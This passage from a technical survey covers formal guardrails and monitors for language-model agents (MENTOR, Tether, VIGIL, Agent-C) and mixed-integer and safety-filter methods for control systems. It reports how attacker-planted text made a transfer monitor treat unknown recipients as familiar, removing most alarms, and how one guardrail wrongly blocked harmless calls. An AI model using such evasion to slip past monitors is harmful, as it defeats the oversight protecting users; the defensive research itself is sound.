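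MENTOR, the system that Anand and colleagues built, also computes which calls would help. It starts from a manual in ordinary language, which a group of language models translates into LTL formulas and constraints on the arguments of calls. MENTOR turns the formulas into a finite game graph and marks two kinds of calls in each state. *Unsafe* calls make compliance impossible, and *progressing* calls bring the agent closer to meeting an open obligation. In the travel example, the agent must check the distance before it books anything:

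| Situation | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the distance check | book a train, book a flight, finish | check the distance |
| After a result of 700 km | finish | book a flight |
| After a confirmed booking | | finish |

An SMT solver checks the arguments separately. If the agent asks for business class without a valid reason, the solver looks for permitted values, and MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy.

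MENTOR delivers its advice in one of two ways. The *prompt shield* returns the violated rule and a suggested call as text, which the agent may ignore. The *token shield* changes the probabilities of the next token, a word or part of a word, while the model writes a call:

```
new p(token)  =  0                  if it can only lead to unsafe tool names
                 p(token) + η · b   if it continues a progressing call
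                 p(token)           otherwise
```

MENTOR then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The strength η was 0.5 in the experiments, and *b* starts at 1 and increases each time the agent puts off the call. Suppose a model would repeat the distance check with probability 0.8 and book the flight with probability 0.2, and each choice takes one token. The boost raises 0.2 to 0.7, which becomes about 0.47 after rescaling. If the agent still repeats the check, *b* becomes 2 and the booking's probability rises to 0.6. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because arguments that are acceptable on their own can form a forbidden combination.

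### Commands with hidden effects

The name and arguments of a refund call show what it will do, but a shell command may start a script that reads files and contacts servers. A monitor that checks only the command doesn't detect those actions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that VIGIL can't observe computation inside such a script.

Tether, which Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) designed for coding agents, runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system while a proxy holds its outgoing network requests. Tether records the command's system calls and translates them into abstract actions such as *read*, *copy* and *upload*. If the policy permits them all, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both. This resembles the edit automata that hold actions back, and it works because software can undo changes to a copy of a file.

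Tether remembers the past through security labels on files. Suppose an inventory file is sensitive, a report is public, and the policy allows uploads of public files only:

| Command | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| upload the report | allowed | public |
| copy the inventory into the report | allowed | sensitive |
| upload the report | denied | sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical. The label also carries over through any number of intermediate copies, so one rule covers them all. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a data flow from the first to the second, which prevents missed flows but can cause false alarms.

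Policy authors write the rules in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. They can prove, for example, that a policy never allows network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. The proof is about abstract actions, so the guarantee also depends on Tether correctly translating operating-system requests into those actions.

### How the systems performed

| System | Rule language | Point of intervention | Benchmark | Result |
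|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | temporal predicates, translated into first-order logic | while the model writes a call | τ-bench (customer service) | no violations; tasks completed in compliance rose by about 19 to 35 points with small models and 1.5 to 4.8 with frontier models |
| VIGIL | fixed temporal forms, translated into SMT | before a call takes effect | 152 labeled agent runs | found 95.8% of the violations; 89.6% of alarms were correct |
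| MENTOR (prompt shield) | LTL and argument constraints | before a call takes effect | MANTRA (following manuals) | tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose by 3 to 27 points with two commercial models |
| Tether | rules over labeled files and connections, in Lean 4 | after a trial run | two sets of coding-agent runs | blocked all attacks in scope; false alarms in 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs |

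The rows measure different things. The figures for VIGIL and Tether measure how well each system distinguishes harmful runs from harmless ones, so they don't show how often an agent would finish its task under either system. Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace every action. It excludes runs that involved databases or background services, and attacks that broke no data-flow rule.

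The two versions of MENTOR suit different agents. On MANTRA, the prompt shield sometimes failed to help Llama 3.1, a small model that didn't always follow the shield's advice, while the token shield raised the model's success rate from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. But on simulated banking tasks from another benchmark, the prompt shield raised the same model's success rate from 0% to 76%, while the token shield raised it only to 43%.

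Agent-C's checks add time. On Qwen3-32B, an ordinary τ-bench task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without any guardrail.

### Alarms on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well general-purpose rules work without tuning to the application. They replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, the first-order monitor described earlier. Their five rules all require approval before a risky action. The risky actions are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing the settings of devices or systems.

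| Recorded runs | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 attacks | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

At these rates, the rules could select runs for human review, but using them to block runs automatically would interrupt too much ordinary work. In the banking part of AgentDojo, they flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs, because both involve making payments.

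Three other monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged exactly the same number of STAC attacks as MonPoly, so MonPoly did not cause the problem. The cause is that the recordings contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user states the task once and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. The condition "without an earlier approval" is therefore always true, and each rule flags every action of its type. A list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. In τ-bench, where a user is present, 52.5% of the runs contained the user's permission before the agent changed any data.

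Rules about data worked better. One such rule flags a transfer only if the recipient never appeared in earlier account records. Compared with a rule that flags every unapproved transfer, it reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, though pooled data from many models confirmed the reduction.

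This rule is only as reliable as the history it uses. Kekatos and colleagues found that text planted by an attacker could make an unknown recipient look familiar, which removed 94% of the alarms on flagged banking runs. When the rule accepted only recipients whose names had come from the agent's own lookups, all of these alarms returned and no new ones appeared on harmless runs.

Prevention also depends on when the alarm comes. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it did so at that call. The study replayed finished runs, so it did not test how an agent would react to a block.

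### Labels from a language model

A shield's guarantee depends on correct labels, and with language-model agents, another language model sometimes supplies them. MENTOR's *labeler* converts the user's request into structured data, such as a trip from Toronto to Chicago in business class with no urgent reason. When a tool returns free text, the labeler chooses one label from a short list, or none. If it labels a traveler's message, "The client would like to see me tomorrow," as an urgent reason, MENTOR may allow business class even though every later step of its reasoning is correct.

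Anand and colleagues found that open-weight models did poorly on this task, while a small commercial model did well enough, as did a small open-weight model after special training. Such tests show that labels are usually good enough on the benchmark, but they don't bound the errors in new text.

The other systems rely less on interpretation. Agent-C looks up who owns an order in the shop's database, using functions that the developers provide, and Tether observes the operating system. Fixed programs also make mistakes, but they make the same ones every time, so an engineer can find and correct them. For example, Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names, and the keyword "ack", meant to detect acknowledgments, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

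Language models also help write the rules, which can introduce errors before the agent starts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Rules about tool calls may be easier to get right. In Kamath and colleagues' test, rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to the same compliance and completion rates as hand-written ones. MENTOR has one model write the rules and another write example traces, then compares their verdicts and revises the rules where they disagree. Anand and colleagues point out that agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the rules are right.

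### Safe actions and unfinished tasks

Even with correct rules and labels, a guardrail can block most unsafe actions while the agent completes few tasks. Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. They report a study on τ-bench in which a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. They call this loss the *verifier tax* and stress that the finding comes from a single study and needs independent replication.

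Kamath and colleagues' results suggest that the tax depends on the guardrail. The table shows their results for Qwen3-32B, including DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge each call:

| Guardrail | Retail: compliant | Retail: compliant and completed | Airline: compliant | Airline: compliant and completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
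| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

On the retail tasks, DynaGuard doubled compliance but cut the safe success rate by more than half. Anand and colleagues observed one way this can happen in an airline run, where DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the user's confirmation. AgentSpec and Agent-C improved both measures. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had a slightly higher safe success rate than Agent-C despite more violations.

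Agent-C's perfect compliance with the rules it enforces is expected from its correctness proof, so the completion rates are a better guide to its practical value. Nearly half of the retail tasks and almost two thirds of the airline tasks were left unfinished or completed incorrectly. Rules about tool calls also do not cover the agent's messages. Anand and colleagues note this limit for MENTOR, where an agent could issue the right refund and then tell the customer the wrong amount.

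## The same rules as constraints in an optimizer

A monitor or a shield checks actions that another program has chosen. If an engineer can describe the system with equations, a solver can choose the actions, with the rules as constraints. The optimization problem is usually a *mixed-integer program*, in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Solvers work best with linear equations and inequalities, so the formula has to be written that way too.

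### From a formula to inequalities

Suppose the tank has to reach 98 liters at some point in the next three seconds and stay at or below 99 throughout. The upper limit is easy to write, as one inequality per second. The requirement to reach 98 is harder because *level* ≥ 98 has to hold at only one of the steps, and the solver has to choose which.

Sadraddini and Belta (2015), in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*, use an encoding that Raman and colleagues introduced in 2014. It gives each comparison a variable *z* at each step, which is 1 if the comparison holds and 0 if it fails. For the comparison *level* ≥ 98, let *y* = *level* − 98, and let K be a constant at least as large as *y* can ever be in either direction, say 100. The constraints are

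```
y  ≤  K · z
y  ≥  −K · (1 − z)
```

If *z* is 1, the second line becomes *y* ≥ 0, so the level must be at least 98, and the first line has no effect. If *z* is 0, the first line requires a level of at most 98, and the second has no effect. The large constant lets *z* switch each inequality on or off. At 95 liters only *z* = 0 is possible, and at 98.5 only *z* = 1.

Larger formulas get their own variables, which further inequalities connect to those of their parts:

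| Formula | Inequalities for its variable *z* |
|---|---|
| φ₁ ∧ ... ∧ φₘ | *z* ≤ *z*ᵢ for every *i*, and *z* ≥ 1 − *m* + (*z*₁ + ... + *z*ₘ) |
| φ₁ ∨ ... ∨ φₘ | *z* ≥ *z*ᵢ for every *i*, and *z* ≤ *z*₁ + ... + *z*ₘ |
| G[a,b] φ | the same as for "and", with one part for each step from *a* to *b* |
| F[a,b] φ | the same as for "or", with one part for each step from *a* to *b* |

"Until" combines these as an "or" over the steps at which φ₂ could hold, with φ₂ at each step joined by "and" to φ₁ at the steps up to then. A last constraint sets the variable of the whole formula to 1. In the example, this forces at least one of the four variables for *level* ≥ 98 to be 1. Only the variables for single comparisons have to be declared as integers, because the inequalities then force the rest to be 0 or 1.

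Every step needs its own variables, so the program can cover only finitely many steps. A rule such as "the tank never overflows" becomes "the tank does not overflow within the planned steps".

### The tank's constraints

For the tank, let *v*(*t*) be 1 if the valve is open during second *t* and 0 if it is closed. The flows are uncertain, so the program tracks the highest and lowest levels that each plan could lead to:

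```
high(t+1)  =  high(t) + 2 · v(t)
low(t+1)   =  low(t) − (1 − v(t))

high(t) ≤ 99
low(t)  ≥ 1
```

The changes per second are the worst-case flows from the shield's model. Solvers don't accept strict inequalities such as *level* < 100, so the limits here are 1 and 99, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' automaton.

The valve rule takes four short inequalities per step:

```
v(t+1) − v(t)  ≤  v(t+2)
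v(t+1) − v(t)  ≤  v(t+3)
v(t) − v(t+1)  ≤  1 − v(t+2)
v(t) − v(t+1)  ≤  1 − v(t+3)
```

If the valve is closed in one second and open in the next, the left side of the first two lines is 1, so the valve must also be open in the two seconds after that. Otherwise, the left side is 0 or −1 and the lines have no effect. The last two lines do the same for closing. Engineers have long used inequalities of this form to schedule power plants, where a unit that starts up must keep running for a minimum number of hours.

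The valve rule needs no large constant and no extra variables, because the valve settings are already 0 or 1. A ten-second plan has ten valve settings, which give 1,024 combinations. If the valve is free to switch at the start, only 60 of these combinations obey the valve rule, so a program could try all 60.

Past settings also limit the plan under this rule, so the last three enter the program as constants. Of the eight possible sequences of three settings, *closed, open, closed* and *open, closed, open* break the rule. The other six match the valve monitor's six live states one to one. For example, *closed, closed, open* is O2, in which the valve must stay open for two more seconds. The optimizer therefore needs the same information about the past as the automaton, but stores it as the last three settings.

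Sadraddini and Belta generalize the idea behind *high* and *low* to any linear system with bounded disturbances. They first rewrite the formula without "not", so that increasing a margin can never turn a satisfied formula into a violated one. Then they replace each margin with its worst possible value at each step. A single set of constraints then covers all disturbances, but it also rules out some good plans. For example, the rule "the level is at least 50 or at most 50" is always true, but if the level could be anywhere from 49 to 51, the lowest possible level fails the first half and the highest fails the second, so the solver rejects the plan.

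### Planning again at every step

Receding-horizon control carries out only the first setting of a plan before planning again. Every second, the tank's controller sets the starting values of both *high* and *low* to the measured level, updates the last three valve settings, and runs the solver to find the permitted plan with the lowest objective value.

At run time, the controller thus consists of a model of the flows, the encoded formula and a solver, with no list of safe states. A shield does the hard computation in advance and then only looks up the answer, whereas the optimizer must solve a new problem before each action is due.

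In *Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Smith, Ahmad and Leahy (2026) explain that little of the problem changes between solver calls. The controller enters the newly measured state and, if a deadline has moved one step closer, fixes the variable for the expired starting time at 0. The solver can start its search from the previous plan, shifted by one step. In a simulation, a disturbance pushed a robot off course at the sixth step. The robot failed its task when it followed its original plan but completed it when it replanned at every step.

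Replanning can also keep a rule that no single plan covers entirely. Sadraddini and Belta prove that the executed trace satisfies the formula at all times if the solver finds a permitted plan at every step, with the past included in the constraints. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a plan always exists.

### How far ahead to plan

Whether one exists in the tank depends on the number of planned seconds. Suppose the controller plans only one second ahead and its objective rewards a high level. The valve has been closed for a while, the level is 94 liters, and the inflow is at its maximum with no outflow:

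| Second | Level | Highest next level if open | Permitted settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 96 | open, closed |
| 1 | 96 | 98 | open |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | none |

The solver checks only one second ahead. The level cannot exceed 96 in that time, so the solver opens the valve. Two seconds later, no valve setting is permitted, which is the same dead end the controller reached without a shield.

With a longer horizon, the solver notices the danger earlier:

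| Planned seconds | Valve may open up to | Valve may close from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 liters | 2 liters |
| 2 | 95 liters | 3 liters |
| 3 | 93 liters | 4 liters |
| 4 | 93 liters | 4 liters |

With a horizon of three seconds or more, the optimizer's limits match the shield's. At 94 liters, a three-second plan can still include opening the valve after one second, because the third second of inflow would fall beyond the horizon. This is harmless because the controller carries out only the plan's first setting and checks the opening again when it makes the next plan.

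A three-second horizon is enough because the valve can then be switched again, and closing it stops any rise while opening it stops any fall. The engineer has to work out the horizon's length because the solver checks only the horizon it is given.

The worst-case flows are as important as the horizon. With average flows, an open valve raises the level by 1 liter per second. A solver that plans three seconds ahead on this assumption would open the valve at 96 liters, and the level could then reach 102. Sadraddini and Belta observed the same problem in a simulated system whose position had to visit each of two regions at least once in any five consecutive steps. A controller that ignored small random disturbances sometimes broke the rule, while one that planned for the worst case kept it and stayed further inside the regions.

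Planning for the worst case over a long horizon causes the opposite problem. Starting from 50 liters, a plan can keep the valve open for at most 24 seconds in total, since each second could add 2 liters, and closed for at most 49, since each second could remove 1 liter. So no plan can last longer than 73 seconds, even though the shield can keep the tank safe forever.

The reason is the order of choices:

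```
Plan:     ∃ v(0), v(1), v(2), ...   for all flows
Shield:   ∃ v(0) for all flows,  ∃ v(1) for all flows,  ...
```

The plan must fix every setting in advance, and those settings must work for all possible flows. A shield's strategy can choose each setting based on the current level. A controller that replans can react in the same way, but the constraints don't account for this. For example, when Sadraddini and Belta increased the disturbances, no six-step plan was robust, and their controller did better with horizons of five and four. A good horizon is therefore long enough to cover commitments such as the valve's three seconds, but not so long that the uncertainty rules out every plan.

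Smith and colleagues use an automaton to shorten the planning horizon. Their robot has to stay in three regions one after another, each within its own time window, and avoid an obstacle for 50 steps. A program for the whole task has about 150 binary variables. The automaton tracks which region comes next, and the controller plans only to the end of that region's window, at most 11 steps ahead, using 30 binary variables or fewer.

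The tank's problem recurs here in a new form. A plan that ends with the first region can leave the robot unable to reach the second in time. The controller then reports that no plan exists and stops. Smith and colleagues' guarantee holds only if this never happens.

### When no plan exists

The tank's controller still has to set the valve when the solver's constraints are infeasible. Sadraddini and Belta therefore *soften* the constraints. They add a variable ζ ≥ 0 to the margins and penalize it heavily in the objective, by 100,000 per unit in their experiments. If a permitted plan exists, the solver sets ζ to 0. Otherwise the penalty effectively overrides the rest of the objective, and the solver finds the smallest ζ that makes a plan possible.

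Suppose an engineer softens only the tank's level limits, so the upper limit becomes 99 + ζ. At 98 liters with one second of the valve rule left, the solver sets ζ to 1 and keeps the valve open, which may fill the tank to 100 liters. If the engineer softens the valve rule instead, the solver closes the valve a second early. The engineer has to decide in advance which rule the solver may violate, as with the repaired specifications of the mine pump.

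*Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) relaxes the time bounds and keeps the thresholds fixed. If the tank cannot reach 98 liters within three seconds, softening the threshold might lead to a plan that reaches 97.5 liters in time, while their method might lead to one that reaches 98 liters after four seconds. They suggest this for tasks such as handling an object at a fixed place, where coming close is useless. The method lengthens the interval for "eventually" and shortens it for "always", up to a limit the user sets. If that is not enough, it drops the subtask.

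Their measure of relaxation runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the subtask is removed) and is averaged over tasks joined by "and". Ordinary robustness instead depends only on the worst violation, so once one task has failed badly, doing better on the others doesn't improve the score.

### Why some programs take so long to solve

The tank's program is tiny, but worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. The original encoding introduces at least one binary variable for each comparison at each step, so doubling the horizon doubles their number. Sadraddini and Belta's controller needed less than 0.1 seconds per step for a system with two state variables, but they conclude that real-time use is limited to small systems.

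Solvers use *branch-and-bound* to avoid trying every combination. They fix some of the binary variables at 0 or 1 and let the others take any value from 0 to 1. This *relaxed* problem is quick to solve. If it has no solution, or its best cost is worse than that of a plan already found, the solver can discard all combinations that share the fixed values.

The method works well only if the relaxed problem resembles the real one. In the relaxed tank problem, the valve can be five-sixths open. When the tank holds 94 liters, opening the valve that far would add at most 5 liters in three seconds, so a relaxed plan may open it immediately, which no real plan may do.

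Kurtz and Lin (2021), in *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic*, improved the relaxation by using more binary variables. Their robot must visit several kinds of waypoints in a grid while avoiding obstacles. The standard encoding has one variable for each cell and step, and its relaxation can spread the robot over several cells and let parts of it jump between non-adjacent cells. Kurtz and Lin use one variable for each possible move at each step, which rules out such jumps.

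For a task with six kinds of waypoints, the time to find the best path fell from 1 hour 25 minutes to 26 seconds. In a simpler task, the new encoding had 11,760 binary variables instead of 1,600, but took 0.47 seconds instead of 12.7.

A year later, Kurtz and Lin (2022) took the opposite approach for STL in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*. They observe that only "or" involves a choice, so "and", "always" and comparisons on their own need no binary variables. A choice among many options needs only enough binary digits to number them. If the tank has to reach 98 liters at some point in the next 60 seconds, six binary variables, instead of 60, can identify the second when it does.

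They tested both encodings on a simulated robot in four tasks. The table gives solving times in seconds:

| Task | 25 steps, older | 25 steps, newer | 50 steps, older | 50 steps, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two targets, then a goal | 0.7 | 0.6 | 749 | 13 |
| Narrow passages | 2.3 | 5.9 | 169 | 158 |
| Five groups of targets | 3.4 | 16.8 | over 7,500 | 2,666 |
| Keys and doors | 8.5 | 8.8 | over 7,500 | 1,392 |

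The new encoding was faster on all four tasks with 50 steps, but slower on three of them with 25. Kurtz and Lin suspect that the solver's preprocessing uses the old encoding's extra binary variables to simplify the problem. Without preprocessing, the old encoding took over an hour on the narrow passages with 25 steps, and the new one took about a minute. So the number of binary variables is a poor predictor of solving time. Even the new encoding needed more than 20 minutes for two of the 50-step tasks, which is far too long for a controller that replans at every step.

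### Encodings from 2025 and 2026

Recent work continues to develop both more compact encodings and methods that avoid binary variables. Smith and colleagues write their rules in a logic that directly expresses the order of tasks. Their encoding was slightly slower on average than an STL translation of the same rules when there were few tasks, but faster when there were four or more.

Binary variables make the optimization even harder when the system's motion is nonlinear. In 2025, Han, Verhagen and Tumova replaced them with continuous weights in an exact reformulation. Each option in an "or" gets a weight between 0 and 1, the weights add up to 1, and the weighted average of the options' margins must not be negative. That average can't exceed the largest margin, so at least one option must hold.

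*Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani, 2026) shows that the choice remains and that a solver can still get it wrong. In the paper's example, a controller can choose any position from −1 to 1 and has to reach one of two goals. The goal between −1.5 and −0.5 is reachable, but the one between 1.5 and 2.5 is not. Solvers for nonlinear problems usually improve a starting guess step by step. Starting from 0.9, such a solver can shift all the weight to the nearer, unreachable goal, move to 1 and get stuck there.

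Their own method makes the choices outside the solver. It lists the formula's *implicants*. Each implicant is a set of inequalities at particular times that together are enough to satisfy the formula. The task of reaching 98 liters within three seconds has four implicants, one for each time at which the level could be at least 98 liters. The method has three steps.

1. Compute a rough trajectory using a smooth approximation of the robustness.
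2. Rank the implicants by their smallest margin on that trajectory. If the rough levels are 95, 96.5, 98.5 and 98, the implicant for second 2 comes first.
3. Solve an ordinary nonlinear program for the first implicant. If that fails, try the next one.

A bad ranking slows the search but never removes an implicant, so the method still finds a plan if the solver can find one for at least one implicant.

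In the main test, simulated vehicles have to register at a charging station and then reach a goal without colliding. The comparison is with a mixed-integer solver that uses binary variables only for "or", with ten runs per row and a limit of 10,000 seconds:

| Vehicles | Ranked implicants | Mixed-integer solver, successful runs | Mixed-integer solver, average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
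| 3 | 17 s | 10 of 10 | 132 s |
| 4 | 13 s | 10 of 10 | 563 s |
| 5 | 65 s | 9 of 10 | 1,301 s |
| 6 | 42 s | 3 of 10 | 2,098 s |
| 7 | 76 s | 2 of 10 | 6,492 s |
| 8 | 135 s | 1 of 10 | 5,046 s |

The advantage is large, but each plan covers only ten seconds, in 20 half-second steps. Every plan took longer than that to compute, so at these speeds the method can plan a mission in advance but cannot replan at every step.

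It also removes only the choices that come from the formula. The vehicles' speed and steering vary continuously, but the tank's valve is either open or closed. An integer-free method for the tank would have to try the valve settings one by one too, or leave them as binary variables.

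## What a monitor or shield adds to optimizer constraints

The tank's shield and a solver that plans three seconds ahead both allow the valve to open at any level up to 93 liters, so compiling the rules doesn't make the tank safer than well-chosen constraints do. The case for monitors and shields rests on the practical claims that they work with any controller, remain valid after it is retrained, can be inspected separately, run by table lookup, and can check systems that have no optimizer.

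### Guarding an existing controller

A shield can guard an existing controller, whereas an optimizer that chooses the actions replaces the controller. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that a shield needs no access to the controller's inner workings, and that one shield can work with many variants of the same controller. They add that shielding usually takes less computation than verifying a neural network in advance.

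Constraints can do the same job if the solver checks actions that another program proposes. A *predictive safety filter* looks for a plan that starts with the proposed action and ends in a *terminal set*, a set of states from which a simple backup rule is known to keep the system safe. For the tank, the terminal set could contain every state with the level between 1 and 99 liters and the valve free to switch. The backup rule could be to open the valve below 2 liters, close it above 97, and otherwise leave it as it is.

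*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) gives an algorithm for such a filter. Suppose the filter plans three seconds ahead, and the agent tries to open the valve at 90 liters.

1. The solver finds the plan *open, open, open*. The level can reach at most 96 liters, and the valve is then free to switch, so the plan ends in the terminal set. The filter opens the valve.
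2. One second later, the filter looks for a new three-second plan. If it finds none, it plans only for the two seconds that remain of the old plan.
3. If the search for a full-length plan keeps failing, the old plan still brings the tank into the terminal set, where the backup rule takes over.

If the agent proposes opening the valve at 94 liters, the filter keeps the valve closed because no plan that starts with "open" is certain to end in the terminal set.

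The filter does not depend on where the proposals come from. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) describes such filters as a way to guard both learned controllers and human operators, and demonstrates its own filter on a driver-assistance system.

A guard doesn't even need a formula or equations. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a small language model to guard larger agents. It estimates how close an agent will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it from now on:

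```
V(state)  =  the maximum over all policies of
             the minimum over time of the margin to failure
```

For a shopping agent, the margin could be the money left in the user's budget. If the estimate for a proposed action is not positive, the guardrail replaces the action with a safer one. Pandya and colleagues prefer this to a refusal, because an agent that refuses to steer a car toward safety can cause an accident. The same guardrail can protect several agents without access to their weights or training data. In simulated driving, shopping and driver assistance, it was more reliable than guardrails that block actions based on text labels. But it doesn't offer the guarantee of a compiled shield, because its estimates are learned.

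A guard is independent of the controller because it sits between the controller and the environment. A solver can sit there too, so shields have this advantage only over constraints inside a planner, which disappear when someone replaces the planner with a neural network.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* checks an action without making a plan. It is a function *h* of the system's state that is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows an action only if

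```
dh/dt  ≥  −α · h
```

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge of the safe set, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

Suppose a tank has an adjustable valve that lets in *u* liters per second, where *u* is between 0 and 2, and there is no three-second rule. Let *h* be 99 − *level*. If nobody draws water, *h* falls at rate *u*, so the condition becomes *u* ≤ α(99 − *level*). With α = 0.5, the filter allows at most 1 liter per second at 97 liters and 0.5 at 98. If the controller proposes 1.8 at 97 liters, the filter reduces the inflow to 1.

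With several inputs, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the inputs enter the equations of motion linearly, this search is a *quadratic program*, which minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) contrasts this with a predictive filter, which must solve a control problem over its whole horizon.

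The original valve needs a barrier function that takes the three-second rule into account. Let *r* be the number of seconds for which the valve still has to stay open:

```
h  =  99 − level − 2r
```

In O2, where *r* is 2, *h* is nonnegative for levels up to 95 liters. In O1 and O0, the limits are 97 and 99. These are exactly the upper limits of the winning region. If the valve opens at level *L*, the next state is O2 with up to *L* + 2 liters, so *h* could be as low as 93 − *L*. Keeping *h* nonnegative again gives the limit of 93.

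One line of arithmetic thus replaces the upper half of the shield's table, but somebody has to work out that line, whereas shield synthesis finds the right limits automatically. The more obvious choice, 99 − *level*, would let the valve open at 97 liters, and the next reading could then be 99 with two more seconds of inflow to come.

The two techniques also work together. Li and Belta compile a temporal formula into an automaton and use it to define the safe sets for their barrier functions. In their example, a robot may not enter regions *a* or *b* before visiting *c*. Doing so puts the automaton in a *trap state*, from which the robot can no longer satisfy the formula. The automaton tracks whether the robot has visited *c*, which a barrier function over positions alone cannot do, and a quadratic program adjusts the learning agent's actions.

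### What a solver needs to stay safe forever

A plan that satisfies the constraints for ten seconds may end in a state from which no plan satisfies them. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a predictive filter can always find another plan if its terminal set is *control invariant*, meaning that from every state in the set, some action keeps the system in it. When the flows are uncertain, that action has to work for every possible flow. The shield's winning region is the largest such set that contains only safe states.

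If the engineer uses the winning region as the terminal set, a one-second horizon is enough. At 94 liters, opening the valve could lead to O2 at 96 liters, which is above the limit of 95, so the solver finds no permitted plan that starts with "open". With this terminal set and horizon, the solver adds almost nothing to what the shield's table already does.

The terminal set can also be much smaller than the winning region. For a car, it might contain only states in which the car is stationary, provided the horizon is long enough for it to brake. The solver then determines at runtime which other states are safe. The survey describes this as shifting work from computing sets in advance to optimizing online.

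A small terminal set doesn't always work. Suppose the tank's terminal set covered only levels from 40 to 60 liters. At 90 liters, the controller can close the valve but cannot force anyone to draw water, so no plan would be certain to reach the terminal set, however long the horizon. The filter would then permit no action, even though the tank is safe at that level.

The optimizer in the previous section had no terminal set. We knew its three-second horizon was long enough only from a separate argument that a valve free to switch can stop any rise or fall. That argument took the place of a terminal set, and the engineer would have to find a new argument for every plant. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021), which plans with a model estimated from data, leaves lasting feasibility to future research and names an invariant safe set as one of the requirements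 for it.

The best argument for compilation is that an optimizer's constraints can't guarantee safety beyond the planned steps without an invariant set or an equivalent proof. An engineer who wants a lasting guarantee has to do at least part of the shield's computation, although a small invariant set that is easy to derive by hand may be enough.

Some methods fall between the two approaches. Model predictive shielding, for example, simulates a fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. The survey interprets it as a variant of the predictive safety filter. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares it with two related methods based on the states in which each filter does not override the controller.

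Predictive filters can also have an advantage when the model is wrong. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a filter fail. They add a second optimization problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. The tank's shield, by contrast, allows every action once the water behaves in a way the model excludes. An engineer could add a recovery controller to a shield, but the standard construction does not include one.

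### What has to be redone after a change

A shield's guarantee holds for any agent, so it survives retraining. Other changes require more work:

| What changes | Monitor | Shield | Optimizer constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | nothing | nothing | nothing in a filter; a new planner needs the constraints again |
| Reward | nothing | nothing | nothing in a filter; a new objective in a planner |
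| Environment's dynamics | nothing | new model and new synthesis | new coefficients; check the horizon or terminal set again |
| Safety limit | new threshold for a label | new synthesis | new constant; check the horizon or terminal set again |
| Sensors | new program for the labels | new program for the labels; new synthesis if accuracy or resolution changes | new estimate of the state; new safety margins |

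The "nothing" entries for the policy have exceptions. Verification-guided shields, which are active only where a particular network may act unsafely, need a new analysis after retraining. The new controller must also use the same actions and time step as the old one. If it acts ten times per second, the valve rule covers 30 steps instead of three, and the engineer must recompile both the monitor and the shield.

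To see how the row on dynamics works, suppose that a new pump raises the maximum inflow from 2 to 3 liters per second. The old shield still allows the valve to open at 93 liters. With no outflow, the level can rise as follows:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve opens at 93 liters | 93 | 96 | 99 | 102 |
| Valve opens at 90 liters | 90 | 93 | 96 | 99 |

The correct limit is now 90 liters. In the solver's constraints, the engineer changes one coefficient:

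```
high(t+1)  =  high(t) + 3 · v(t)
```

The three-second horizon is still long enough, because a valve that is free to switch can stop any rise. The barrier function needs the same change and becomes 99 − *level* − 3*r*.

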